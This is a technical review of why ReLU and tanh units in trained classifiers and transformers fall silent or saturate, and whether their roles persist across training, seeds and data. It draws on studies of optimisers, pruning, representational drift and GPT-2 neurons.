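A dead unit can sometimes recover if a change in the training data or the earlier layers gives it inputs that make its pre-activation positive. The unit above can't recover this way if its input comes from another ReLU layer, because that input is never negative. A unit with incoming weights of both signs is more likely to recover. Weight decay can also revive a unit with a positive bias if it shrinks the weights but not the bias, because the pre-activation then moves towards the bias.

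Some penalties act on dead units directly. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) describes one that keeps the incoming weights of different units close to perpendicular. When the active units' weights move, the penalty moves the dead units' weights too, which may switch some dead units back on.

Evidence from outside ordinary classifiers suggests that changes in earlier layers revive silent units. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer language model. In the last layer, 12.5% of the hidden units were silent on the first batch of text, and nearly all of these later became active. In the first layer, where fewer earlier parameters can change, 3% were silent and almost none of these became active.

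### Why death is more common than revival

Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, attribute the build-up of dead units to gradient noise from training on small batches. This noise moves the weights of active units but not those of dead ones, so it can make an active unit go dead but can't reactivate it.

Their simplest model treats a unit's distance from the boundary as a random walk that stops at zero. If the distance starts at *w*₀, the probability that the unit is still active after time *t* with learning rate η is

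$$P(\text{active}) = \text{erf}\!\left(\frac{w_0}{\sqrt{2\eta t}}\right)$$

In this model, if 68% of units survive to a certain point in training, 38% survive four times as long. Quadrupling the learning rate instead of the training time also reduces survival to 38%. Every unit eventually dies in the model, but real networks stop losing units when the loss nears zero, because the gradients and their noise also shrink.

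Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tested the asymmetry by training a small fully connected network on 10,000 MNIST images. About as many units died when they used only the noisy part of the gradient as in ordinary training. Far fewer died when they added artificial noise to the weights of every unit than when they added it only to the weights of active units. These last two conditions differ only in whether the noise reaches dead units, so the result is good evidence for the mechanism.

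Wild and Anderson doubt that units fall silent by accident. In their transformer, few units turned off during the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, and many turned off soon afterwards. They suggest that the network is settling on a particular set of features. But the timing is weak evidence against the noise account, because a random walk also takes time to reach the boundary. The share of units in use fell from 77% to 70% as the peak learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.003, which fits the noise account, but it didn't fall further at 0.005.

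### Regularisation and the optimiser

In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found more dead units with higher learning rates, smaller batches, stronger regularisation and wider layers. They also found more with Adam than with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum.

In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) separated the effects of the optimiser and the regularisation. Their network had seven convolutional layers with ReLU and batch normalisation. They counted a filter as silent if its activation never exceeded 10⁻¹² anywhere in any training image. L2 regularisation shrinks the weights through a term added to the gradient, while weight decay shrinks them in a separate step.

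| Training | CIFAR-10: silent filters | CIFAR-10: test error | CIFAR-100: silent filters | CIFAR-100: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, L2 of 0.0001 | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 37.4% |
| SGD, L2 of 0.001 | 27% | 21.8% | 23% | 47.1% |
| Adam, no regularisation | 3% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Adam, weight decay of 0.0001 | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |
| Adam, L2 of 0.0001 | 71% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |

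Two networks can therefore have similar accuracy even though one has no silent filters and most of the other's are silent. The share of near-silent units reflects the training recipe at least as much as the task. The effect also occurs with RMSProp, which, like Adam, adapts its step sizes. In a follow-up, *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2019) report that the same L2 setting with RMSProp left 72% of filters silent on CIFAR-10.

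Batch normalisation helps explain how regularisation silences a filter. It standardises the filter's pre-activation to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. If the offset is negative, shrinking the scale is enough to silence the filter. With an offset of −0.1 and a scale of 1, for example, the filter is active when the standardised value exceeds 0.1, which happens about 46% of the time if the values are normally distributed. With a scale of 0.02, the value has to exceed 5, which happens about three times in ten million.

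Adam speeds up this shrinkage because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size. If a filter gets almost no gradient from the task, the L2 term is nearly the whole gradient, and Adam scales it up to a step of about the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, a scale of 1 can shrink almost to zero in about 1,000 steps, which is less than one pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 40. Weight decay of 0.0001 would take about 69,000 steps to reduce the scale to 0.001, and SGD with momentum is about as slow with the same L2 setting.

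This doesn't explain why Adam with weight decay also produced many silent filters. Mehta and colleagues suggest that Adam learns more selective filters than SGD does. In one late layer, all the filters trained with Adam had negative offsets, so each was active at no more than about half of the positions. Some filters trained with SGD had positive offsets.

Selective filters are at greater risk because they rarely get a task gradient, while the regulariser shrinks them at every step. The rarely active unit in the first table would get a task gradient in about 4% of batches of 40 images and 15% of batches of 160. Larger batches should therefore protect such units. On CIFAR-100, the share of silent filters fell from 57% to 29% as the batch size rose from 20 to 160, with the same number of training steps.

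Dufort-Labbé and colleagues attribute the effect of batch size to noise instead, since smaller batches have noisier gradients. Both explanations predict more silent units with smaller batches, so the effect doesn't distinguish between them. Each has separate evidence. Almost no filters fell silent without regularisation in Mehta and colleagues' networks, which supports the first explanation, but noise alone killed units in the small MNIST network, which supports the second.

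Adam can also make noise more dangerous for rarely active units. If a weight has had almost no gradient for a long time and then gets a single one, Adam moves it by about ten times the learning rate over the following steps, however small that gradient was. This figure is for the averaging settings that Mehta and colleagues used (0.9 and 0.99). Plain SGD moves the weight only slightly when the gradient is small. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues likewise trace Adam's effect to its dividing by past gradients.

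### The task, the labels and depth

Silent filters are more common when the network is large for its task. On CIFAR-10, Mehta and colleagues found that the share of silent filters fell from 70% to 51% when they halved the number of filters in most layers, and to 23% when they cut it to a quarter. In a task with 30 kinds of object, 70% of filters were silent when the backgrounds were plain and 57% when they were cluttered. On ImageNet, which is much harder, the same type of network had almost none.

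Changing the labels during training can also silence units. Sokar and colleagues trained a small classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images using SGD with momentum. With fixed labels, the share of dormant units fell during training. When they shuffled the labels every 20 epochs, the share grew, rising sharply at each shuffle. They conclude that shifting targets are the main reason dormant units accumulate in reinforcement learning agents, whose targets depend on their own changing estimates. Ordinary classifiers have fixed labels, so the steady rise in those agents is not a reliable guide to what happens in them.

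The effect of depth depends on the measure. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, recorded how often ReLU units fired in four image classifiers with batch normalisation, averaging over ten training runs. In three of the classifiers, units fired less often from input to output among layers of the same type. In the fourth, VGG-16, firing was least frequent near the middle, at about 20%. Units in layers with skip connections, which carry a signal around some of the layers, generally fired more often.

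These are averages for whole layers, so they don't show how many units never fire. Silent units can be most common in the earliest layers. In a CIFAR-100 network that Mehta and colleagues trained using SGD with strong L2 regularisation, 82% of first-layer filters were silent, compared with 18% in the last convolutional layer. With Adam, silent units were common in both early and late layers. In the transformer, 13% of the first layer's units were active on at least one of the 8,192 tokens in a batch at the end of training, compared with 96% in the last layer.

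Units that seldom fire also learn slowly. Douglas and Yu analysed a single ReLU unit with random inputs and found that, in most directions, the error in its weights shrinks by a factor of about

$$1 - \eta p$$

per step, where *p* is the unit's firing frequency. With a learning rate of 0.01, a unit that fires on half of its inputs halves this error in about 140 steps, while one that fires on 5% needs about 1,400. A unit may therefore look useless partway through training because it has had few chances to learn.

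### Removing silent units

When Mehta and colleagues set the silent filters to zero, the error on test images didn't change. In one version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, they removed 83% of the filters this way and the test error was still 6.5%. Removing the filters was certain to have no effect only on the training images used to identify them, but the test result shows that they also had no important role on new images of the same kind.

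Removing units during training is a harder test, because a silent unit might become useful later. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues removed dead units from ResNet-18 every 1,000 steps, and the final accuracy was almost the same as when they left the units in place. Most of the units would have stayed dead anyway. With Adam, over 99% of the units that died were still dead at the end of training, compared with about 75% with SGD with momentum. Most revivals followed a cut in the learning rate, and most of the revived units soon died again.

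Deliberately silencing more units lowers accuracy. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues developed a method that adds regularisation and noise to kill units, then removes them. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained with Adam was 75.0% accurate with all its units, 71.5% with 62% of them removed and 66.3% with 74% removed. The other methods they tested did worse at similar sizes. A unit may be unnecessary once it has died, but its death can still have made the network less accurate.

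The transformer study supports the same point, though it also did not use ordinary classifiers. After 50,000 of 1 million training steps, Wild and Anderson identified the hidden units that were silent on one batch, about 30% of the total. They held these units at zero for the rest of training, which they describe as the last 90%, though their step counts give 95%. Accuracy did not differ statistically from that of a normal run. When they instead zeroed the same share of units chosen at random, performance collapsed.

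The random mask mostly removed active units, so its failure is not surprising. The failure does show that not every 30% of the network's units can be removed without harm.

Wild and Anderson then trained a new network whose layers started with only as many units as the original network had ended up using. The smaller network performed substantially worse. It ended up using 80% of its units, compared with 71% in the original, but only 18% of those in its first layer. These results suggest that the original network's silent units were not useless from the start. A network may need spare units early in training because nobody can tell in advance which ones will develop useful features.

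In game-playing agents, Sokar and colleagues found that removing dormant units during training did not hurt performance. But an agent's network with many dormant units learned new targets less well than a freshly initialised network. Dormant units can therefore be unnecessary for the current task even if their dormancy makes the network less able to learn another. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dormancy, though, because the older network's active units also differed from those of the new one.

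### Leaky ReLU

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small number, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. Its gradient is therefore never exactly zero, but units can still fall silent. In reinforcement learning, Sokar and colleagues found only slightly fewer dormant units with leaky ReLU. In the CIFAR-100 classifier trained using Adam and L2, Mehta and colleagues found that it reduced the share of silent filters from 47% to 41%.

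Other changes to that classifier had larger effects. Cutting the learning rate of the batch-normalisation scale by a factor of ten reduced the share to 33%. AMSGrad, a version of Adam with a longer memory of past gradients, reduced it to 13%. These results support the view that regularisation, and not only the flat part of ReLU, was silencing the filters. A leaky unit whose input is always negative still gets only 1% of the normal gradient, while the regulariser acts at full strength.

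The choice of activation function matters more when the training data change. Lillo and Cheney compared activation functions on CIFAR-100. When they trained on all the classes together, ReLU and leaky ReLU were equally accurate, at about 72%. When they trained on one group of classes at a time, ReLU reached 24.4% and leaky ReLU 28.6%.

### Saturated tanh and sigmoid units

A unit saturated at the same value on every input can be removed without changing the network's outputs if its constant contribution is first added to the next layer's biases. Suppose a tanh unit always outputs −1 and has outgoing weights of 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4 to three classes. It adds −0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 to their logits on every input. Setting the unit to zero without adding these amounts to the output biases could change many predictions.

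*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) uses this correction for ReLU units that have lost all their incoming weights and so output a constant. The correction is equivalent to mean ablation for a unit whose output never varies. It is only an approximation for a unit that is saturated on most but not all inputs.

Kooi, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Hadamard Representation* that saturated tanh units are more harmful than dead ReLU units because their constant output acts as a hidden bias. In agents trained to play eight Atari games, about 60% of ReLU units and 40% of tanh units became unresponsive, yet the tanh agents performed worse. In one game, the saturated units' constant contribution grew to about the size of the responsive units' contribution.

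This shows that counting unresponsive units is a poor way to compare activation functions. The hidden biases may not have caused the worse performance, because training can adjust the ordinary biases to cancel them. Tanh may also have other disadvantages. When Lillo and Cheney trained on all the CIFAR-100 classes together, tanh reached 66.5% and sigmoid 58.8%, both well below ReLU.

Kooi and colleagues also replaced each tanh unit with the product of two tanh units, which is constant only if both saturate. The share of unresponsive units fell from 39% to 30%, and performance improved. If the two units saturated independently, the share should have fallen to about 15%, so units in a pair evidently tend to saturate together. Performance might have improved for a reason other than reduced saturation, because the product can represent more complex functions than a single unit.

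### Rarely active units that matter

A unit with a low average activation can still be important. Suppose the rarely active unit in the first table fires only on images of one class, which makes up 0.1% of the data. It adds 6 to that class's logit, putting the class 4 ahead of its strongest rival. Removing the unit would leave the class 2 behind.

| | With the unit | Without the unit |
|---|---|---|
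| Accuracy on the rare class | 100% | 0% |
| Correct answers among 10,000 test images | 9,500 | 9,490 |

The network can no longer recognise the class, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for random variation.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in trained networks. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Zhou and colleagues, in which removing class-specific units hardly changed overall accuracy but could seriously reduce accuracy on the class concerned. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts the damage from removing it, but this doesn't contradict the earlier result, because they measured damage across all classes.

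Most pruning tests would not detect such a loss. To save time, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues identified dead units from 512 training images, or 2,048 for ImageNet. A unit that fires on one image in 1,000 has a 60% chance of staying silent on 512 images and a 13% chance on 2,048. They repeated the check throughout training, so their method would probably remove such a unit eventually. CIFAR-10 has only ten equally common classes, so the problem has little chance to appear there. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the reported accuracies are averages over all of them.

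The transformer test has the same weakness. A unit that fires on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of staying silent for a whole batch of 8,192. The mask probably included some such units, and removing them would barely change average accuracy.

Recent classifiers contain many units that are silent for whole classes. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units until neural collapse set in. They then counted how many units in the last hidden layer never fired on any training image of a given class:

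| Image collection | Units silent for a given class, on average | Units silent for some classes but not all |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26% | 60% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 29% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 24% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56% | All but one |

Almost every unit in the layer is active for some CIFAR-100 class, but more than half are silent on images of a single class. Most of these units are not rare in the sense of the counterexample, since the average CIFAR-100 unit responds to images from about 44 of the 100 classes. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto didn't remove any units, so their results show that silence is often selective but not how much the selective units matter. Measuring accuracy for each class before and after removing the units that fire least often would test this directly.

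## Whether roles persist across training, seeds and data

A claim that hidden units keep their roles can mean four different things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another. (A seed is the number that fixes a run's random starting weights and the order of its training data.)

| Kind of stability | What one compares | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| One unit over training | The same unit at two points in one run | A unit excites class 1 at epoch 30 and is silent at epoch 300 |
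| Matched units across seeds | A unit and its closest counterpart in a network trained from another seed | One network has a unit like Q and the other has none |
| Proportions across seeds | The share of units in each role | One run ends with 10% near-silent units, another with 60% |
| One trained unit across datasets | The same unit, with fixed weights, on two sets of inputs | A unit is silent on digits but fires on letters |

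For example, 30% of the units could be near-silent in every run even if no unit in one run resembled any unit in another.

### One unit over a training run

Hidden units can stop responding while a network is still improving. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) mainly study a rule for regulating hidden layers, but their comparison network is an MNIST classifier without the rule. They trained this network, which has ten hidden layers of 784 tanh units, for 300 epochs with Adam and weight decay. After every epoch, they recorded the activations of the same 1,000 randomly chosen hidden units on the same 1,000 test images. The ranges below cover three training runs.

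| Epoch | Active units out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 870–880 |
| 35 | 590–640 |
| 50 | 220–250 |
| 300 | 67–78 |

Validation accuracy kept rising over the same period, to 98.3–98.5%, but about nine in ten of the roles assigned at epoch 30 would have needed revision by the end.

A unit is "active" here if its activation has a standard deviation of at least 0.001 over the images. This measures variation, not size, so a tanh unit stuck at −1 counts as inactive even though it isn't near-silent. The counts alone don't show whether the stuck activations are close to zero, but they may well be, because each layer normalises its pre-activations and then applies a learned scale and offset, both of which weight decay could shrink.

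Cohen and Gilmore also linked pairs of active units whose activations rose and fell together, starting with the strongest correlations, until each unit had three links on average. From epoch 75 onwards, the Jaccard index between consecutive epochs' graphs, which is the number of links found in both divided by the number found in either, averaged 0.68. If both graphs have the same number of links, this means that about 81% of links survive from one epoch to the next, rather than the 68% that Cohen and Gilmore report.

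For comparison, graphs built from separate sets of test images at the end of training had an index of 0.84, meaning they shared about 91% of their links. The links therefore changed more from epoch to epoch than with the choice of images. This is only weak evidence that units changed what they respond to, since a small shift in correlations can remove one pair from the graph and add another.

The loss of active units is not universal. In a small convolutional network trained on the same digits, 950–954 of the 1,000 sampled units were still active at the end of training. That network was trained with a different optimiser and had only two convolutional layers, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

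### Slow change after the task is learned

In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024) kept training networks long after the loss had settled. Their main network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and predicts what an agent moving along a corridor will see next, so it is not a classifier. They added a small random change to every weight at each step and counted a unit as active if its activation was above zero on at least one input.

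The loss fell quickly and then stayed level, while the share of active units continued to fall for far longer. The remaining units became more specific to particular positions in the corridor. Ratzon and colleagues distinguish three overlapping phases:

| Phase | Performance | Activity statistics, such as the share of active units | What individual units respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | Changes | Change | Changes |
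| Directed drift | Steady | Change | Changes |
| Null drift | Steady | Steady | Changes |

In the last phase, the proportion of active units is stable but the individual units are not.

They explain the directed phase with the loss (*xy*)². One can think of *x* as a linear unit's incoming weight, *y* as its outgoing weight, and 0 as the target output for an input of 1. If *y* is 0, the loss is zero whatever *x* is. Suppose *x* is 3 and noise moves *y* to 0.1. The gradient is then 1.8 for *y* and 0.06 for *x*, so the next step mostly undoes the noise but also shrinks *x* a little. The gradient for *x* is also 0.06 if noise moves *y* to −0.1, so noise in either direction shrinks *x*, and the effect adds up over many steps. A ReLU unit that is silent on every input is the end point of this process, because small changes to its weights no longer affect the output.

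The result held across most of the 1,151 simulations, which varied the task, the learning rule and the noise. With gradient descent and no noise, nothing changed after the loss settled. With Adam, the number of active units fell even without added noise. When the noise was in the target outputs instead of the weights, fewer units became completely inactive, but units still came to fire on fewer inputs. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) proves that a sigmoid or tanh network trained on only one example with noisy targets moves towards simpler solutions. This movement is slower than the initial fall in the loss.

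An ordinary classifier may drift less than the networks Ratzon and colleagues studied, because its batch noise shrinks as the loss approaches zero, whereas they kept adding noise at full strength.

Batch noise alone can still cause drift. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) shows this for a linear network and finds that the hidden response to an input drifts more slowly if the input appears more often. If the same is true of classifiers, responses to rare classes should be the least stable. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) reports that hidden representations of MNIST images roughly rotate during continued training, so that each unit comes to respond to a mixture of what several units responded to before. Those networks learned compressed versions of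 the images and did not classify them.

Dropout, which silences random units at each training step, is another source of noise. According to *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, dropout makes convolutional networks drift much as the visual cortex of mice does, where the most active neurons tended to become less active over days. Some of that decline would be expected simply because those neurons were chosen for their high activity.

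In *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, performance stayed good as the hidden units drifted because their outgoing weights continually adjusted. Freezing the outgoing weights while the hidden weights drifted at random made performance much worse.

Activations alone can't show whether a role has lasted. Suppose unit P gradually switches from responding mainly to class 1 to responding mainly to class 2, and its centred weights to classes 1, 2 and 3 change from 1.3, −0.7 and −0.6 to −0.7, 1.3 and −0.6. P has gone from exciting class 1 to inhibiting it, but if the classes are equally common, its overall mean activation could be the same.

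The two-class theorem guarantees that outgoing weights keep their initial signs if the two layers start out balanced, but ordinary starting weights are not balanced. Comparing the signs of the centred weights before and after training would test whether they persist in a real classifier. Chance agreement is 50%. If the weights before and after training were normally distributed around zero with a correlation of 0.5, about 67% of the signs would agree. The drift studies above don't report this comparison, so they don't show how often a unit switches between excitation and inhibition.

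### Matching units between networks

A unit's position in a layer has no meaning outside its own network. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) notes that reordering the hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, and the random starting weights determine which one a training run produces.

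Cohen and Gilmore averaged the weights of five of their ordinary MNIST networks, matching units by position, and the resulting network was 10.1% accurate, which is chance level. The activations of units in the same position were almost uncorrelated across seeds. Yet whole layers were very similar, scoring 0.89–0.97 out of 1 on CKA, a similarity measure that ignores the order of the units. Units could still have counterparts in other networks despite the near-zero correlation, because two identical layers in different orders would give much the same result.

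The usual solution is to run both networks on the same inputs and pair units whose activations correlate. Here is an invented example with three units from each of two runs. Each unit's activation depends only on the input's class, and the classes are equally common.

| Unit | Run | Activation on class 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2.0, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Q | 1 | 0.1, 1.8, 1.6 |
| T | 1 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 |
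| U | 2 | 0.2, 3.0, 3.4 |
| V | 2 | 0.1, 0.2, 1.2 |
| W | 2 | 0.9, 0, 0.1 |

The correlations between the runs are:

| | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.99 | −0.57 | 0.99 |
| Q | 0.98 | 0.48 | −1.00 |
| T | −0.68 | 0.11 | 0.82 |

P matches W even though W is less than half as active. Correlation ignores this difference, which is useful because the scale of ReLU units is arbitrary. Q matches U. T also correlates best with W, but if each unit can have only one partner, the pairing with the highest total correlation matches T with V, at 0.11. T would then look unique to run 1, although run 2 has a fairly similar unit in W. A poor one-to-one match can just mean that the same computation is split among different numbers of units in the two runs.

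The next step is to compare the outgoing weights of each matched pair. P and W have the same role for class 1 only if their centred weights to that class have the same sign. Neural collapse would ensure that the signs agree, but in other networks, units with matching activations can have different roles.

P and U have a correlation of −0.99. In a tanh network, they could be the same unit with opposite signs, so matching should use the absolute value of the correlation. In a ReLU network, they are different units with opposite responses and probably opposite roles.

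Units R and S can't be matched this way because the correlation is undefined for a constant activation. In practice, tiny rounding errors produce meaningless correlations, so Cohen and Gilmore exclude inactive units. One can compare the number of units that are silent on every input in each run, but can't match those units individually.

Another approach is to match units by their weights. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) joins each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one list and reorders the units of every network to bring these lists as close as possible to a shared average. This also works for silent units, but rescaling a ReLU unit changes its list without changing what it does. And because outgoing weights are used to choose the pairs, testing whether the paired units' outgoing weights agree is circular.

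### Matched units across seeds

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet from different random starting weights. Their accuracies on ImageNet were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. For each channel in one network, they looked for the most strongly correlated channel in the same layer of another:

| Convolutional layer | Channels with no partner above 0.5 |
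|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Networks can therefore reach nearly identical accuracy without having matching units, especially in the later convolutional layers. Some of the unmatched units are probably cases like unit T. For instance, one network had four channels that responded to green objects and another had three. In the first layer, a weighted sum of about five channels from one network was enough to predict a channel in the other reasonably well.

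The unmatched units are unlikely to be an artefact of using correlation. When Li and colleagues used mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer were the same as with correlation. But they compared only activations, in layers well before the output, so their results don't show whether matched units excite or inhibit the same classes.

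Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) later applied the same idea to language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, comparing five versions of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. For each unit, they took its highest correlation with any unit in each of the other models and averaged these values. They called the unit universal if this average was at least 0.5 higher than its highest correlation with random mixtures of units. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 hidden units (about 1.3%) in the medium-sized model were universal, compared with about 4% in the small model.

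The universal units tended to have large weights and to be off most of the time, with occasional very strong activations. A threshold on average activity might therefore classify many of the units that recur most reliably as near-silent.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the small models during training. The share of universal units rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. More than 80% of the units that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and in the last two layers more than 90% were, compared with about 5% expected by chance. These units therefore kept close counterparts in other models, but the results don't show whether their effects on the output kept the same sign.

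Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing the universal units greatly changed the predictions, while zeroing all the others, about 95% of the hidden units, hardly changed them. This is hard to reconcile with Wild and Anderson's transformer, whose performance collapsed when they zeroed a random 30%, so it needs confirmation.

### Proportions, and the comparison with language models

The proportion of units in each role seems more repeatable than the roles of individual units. Across Cohen and Gilmore's three runs, the final number of active units varied no more than expected from random sampling of units. In Ratzon and colleagues' simulations, networks with the same settings ended up equally sparse if they trained for long enough.

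Li and colleagues found that the spread of mean activations within a layer was almost the same in all four networks, although the most active units differed. A second-layer channel that responded to horizontal lines had a mean activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar channels in two others had means of about 27. Similar units could therefore fall on different sides of an activity threshold in different runs, even if the number below it stayed the same.

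A repeatable split between excitatory and inhibitory units may be only weak evidence that roles are stable. Random signs alone would make about half of the units excitatory for any given class, and class balance can shift that share. A fair test would compare the observed split with the split expected from random signs and class balance.

Language models provide the closest large-scale evidence on signs. They choose the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands with a softmax, so each token is in effect a class. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each unit's output weights by the model's final weight matrix to estimate its effect on every token's logit. They then described three patterns:

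- A **prediction neuron** raises a related set of tokens, such as years, and leaves most others alone.
- A **suppression neuron** lowers a related set and leaves most others alone.
- A **partition neuron** raises one large group of tokens and lowers the rest.

Prediction and suppression neurons were identified from the distribution of each unit's effects. Both types have high kurtosis, which means that a few effects are extreme. The skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. Adding a constant to all of a unit's effects changes neither measure, so the softmax shift that complicates raw weights does not affect them.

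In all five medium-sized models, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the layers, and suppression neurons predominated at the very end. This pattern was very consistent across seeds, even though barely 1% of individual units were universal. This is good evidence that the proportions of signed roles can be stable without a stable set of units.

This is limited evidence about ordinary classifiers. In most layers, a unit's output also passes through later layers, which the calculation ignores. The activation function, GELU, can output small negative values. A final normalisation step also lets some units change the model's confidence without favouring any token, a role the three-way scheme doesn't include.

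Suppression neurons are most active when the next token is one they suppress, whereas unit Q is barely active on the class it inhibits. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain, and help the model avoid overconfidence. Under neural collapse, no unit could be most active on a class it suppresses, because each unit is more active than its average on exactly the classes it excites.

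How many units have a role also depends on the criteria. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, adapted these criteria to OLMo-7B, an openly available language model:

| Role | Units |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 1,319 |
| Suppression | 410 |
| Partition | 1,000 |
| Other named roles | 6 |
| Unclassified | 349,521 |
| Total | 352,256 |

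More than 99% of the units had no role under this scheme, mostly because of the thresholds. The researchers fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000 in advance, then set the excess kurtosis threshold at about 231, high enough to keep the groups separate. A unit that raised 1% of tokens equally and had no effect on the rest would have an excess kurtosis of only 95, so it would remain unclassified despite having a clear excitatory role.

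Gerstner and Schütze propose a different scheme, which compares the directions a unit detects with the direction it adds to the model's internal signal. An enrichment neuron adds more of what it detects, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. The scheme covers every unit because it has a category for those that do neither, which contains 192,377 units, or 55%. It doesn't measure which tokens a unit supports, so it complements the excitatory and inhibitory labels but can't replace them.

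The signs are harder to determine in OLMo than in GPT-2 because OLMo's units are gated. Each unit multiplies two values computed from its input with separate sets of weights, and the resulting activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The same unit can therefore promote a token in one context and suppress it in another. Reversing the signs of one set of incoming weights and of the output weights leaves the unit's contribution unchanged, much like the sign flip for tanh units. Gerstner and Schütze had to guess the usual sign of each unit's activation from its weights, and they call this guess "not very trustworthy".

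Across 12 models with gated units, enrichment was most common in the early-middle layers, and the last layers tended towards depletion. In GPT-2, which has no gated units, depletion was more common in early layers. Proportions can evidently be similar across related designs but differ across others. The study examined finished models, so it doesn't show how the proportions change during training.

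These results are about tokens and internal directions. None of the studies above sorts the units of an ordinary classifier into excitatory, inhibitory and near-silent groups and repeats the sorting across seeds.

### One trained unit on different data

Evaluating a trained network on new data doesn't change its weights, so a ReLU unit in the last hidden layer that excites a class on one dataset also excites it on every other dataset where the unit is active. Near-silence depends on the inputs, so a unit that is near-silent on one dataset may be active on another.

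Unit R in the four-unit example shows how a unit that looks idle can cause an error. Suppose an unusual input gives the other three units their average class-2 activations but raises R's activation from 0.001 to 3. R then adds 2.7 to the class-1 logit and lowers the other two logits. The probability of class 1 rises from 2.5% to about 60%, and the network gives the wrong answer.

Training does little to stop a silent unit from becoming active on an unusual input when the unusual part never varied in the training data. The gradient for an incoming weight is proportional to its input, so a weight from a pixel that is always 0 gets no gradient and keeps its random starting value, apart from any weight decay. Suppose 100 border pixels are always black (0) during training, and a unit's weights from them have a standard deviation of 0.05. If all 100 turn white (1), the unit's pre-activation changes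 by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. A silent ReLU unit with a pre-activation of −0.3 would then have about a 27% chance of becoming active.

Cohen and Gilmore found some evidence that noise in normally empty areas can mislead a classifier. The accuracy of their ordinary convolutional network fell to 74.4% when random noise replaced the pixels of a digit, and to 67.0% when it replaced the same number of background pixels. They didn't measure which hidden units the noise activated, so silent units may or may not have been responsible.

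Gurnee and colleagues describe a language model unit that is active in medical texts, such as research abstracts, but not in other kinds of text. It would look near-silent in a sample without medical texts. However, the collection they used includes medical texts, so these are a rare kind of familiar input rather than an unfamiliar one.

Even a new sample of the same kind of data can change how units appear to be related. In Cohen and Gilmore's convolutional network, the links between co-active units had an overlap of 0.95 from one epoch to the next but only 0.57 between separate sets of 1,000 test images. In their fully connected network, another epoch of training changed the links more than a new set of images did.

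None of these experiments classified the same units as excitatory, inhibitory or near-silent twice, once on familiar data and once on changed data. They show that a near-silent label applies only to the data used to assign it, but they don't establish how many near-silent units in a typical classifier would become active on unfamiliar inputs and change its answers.
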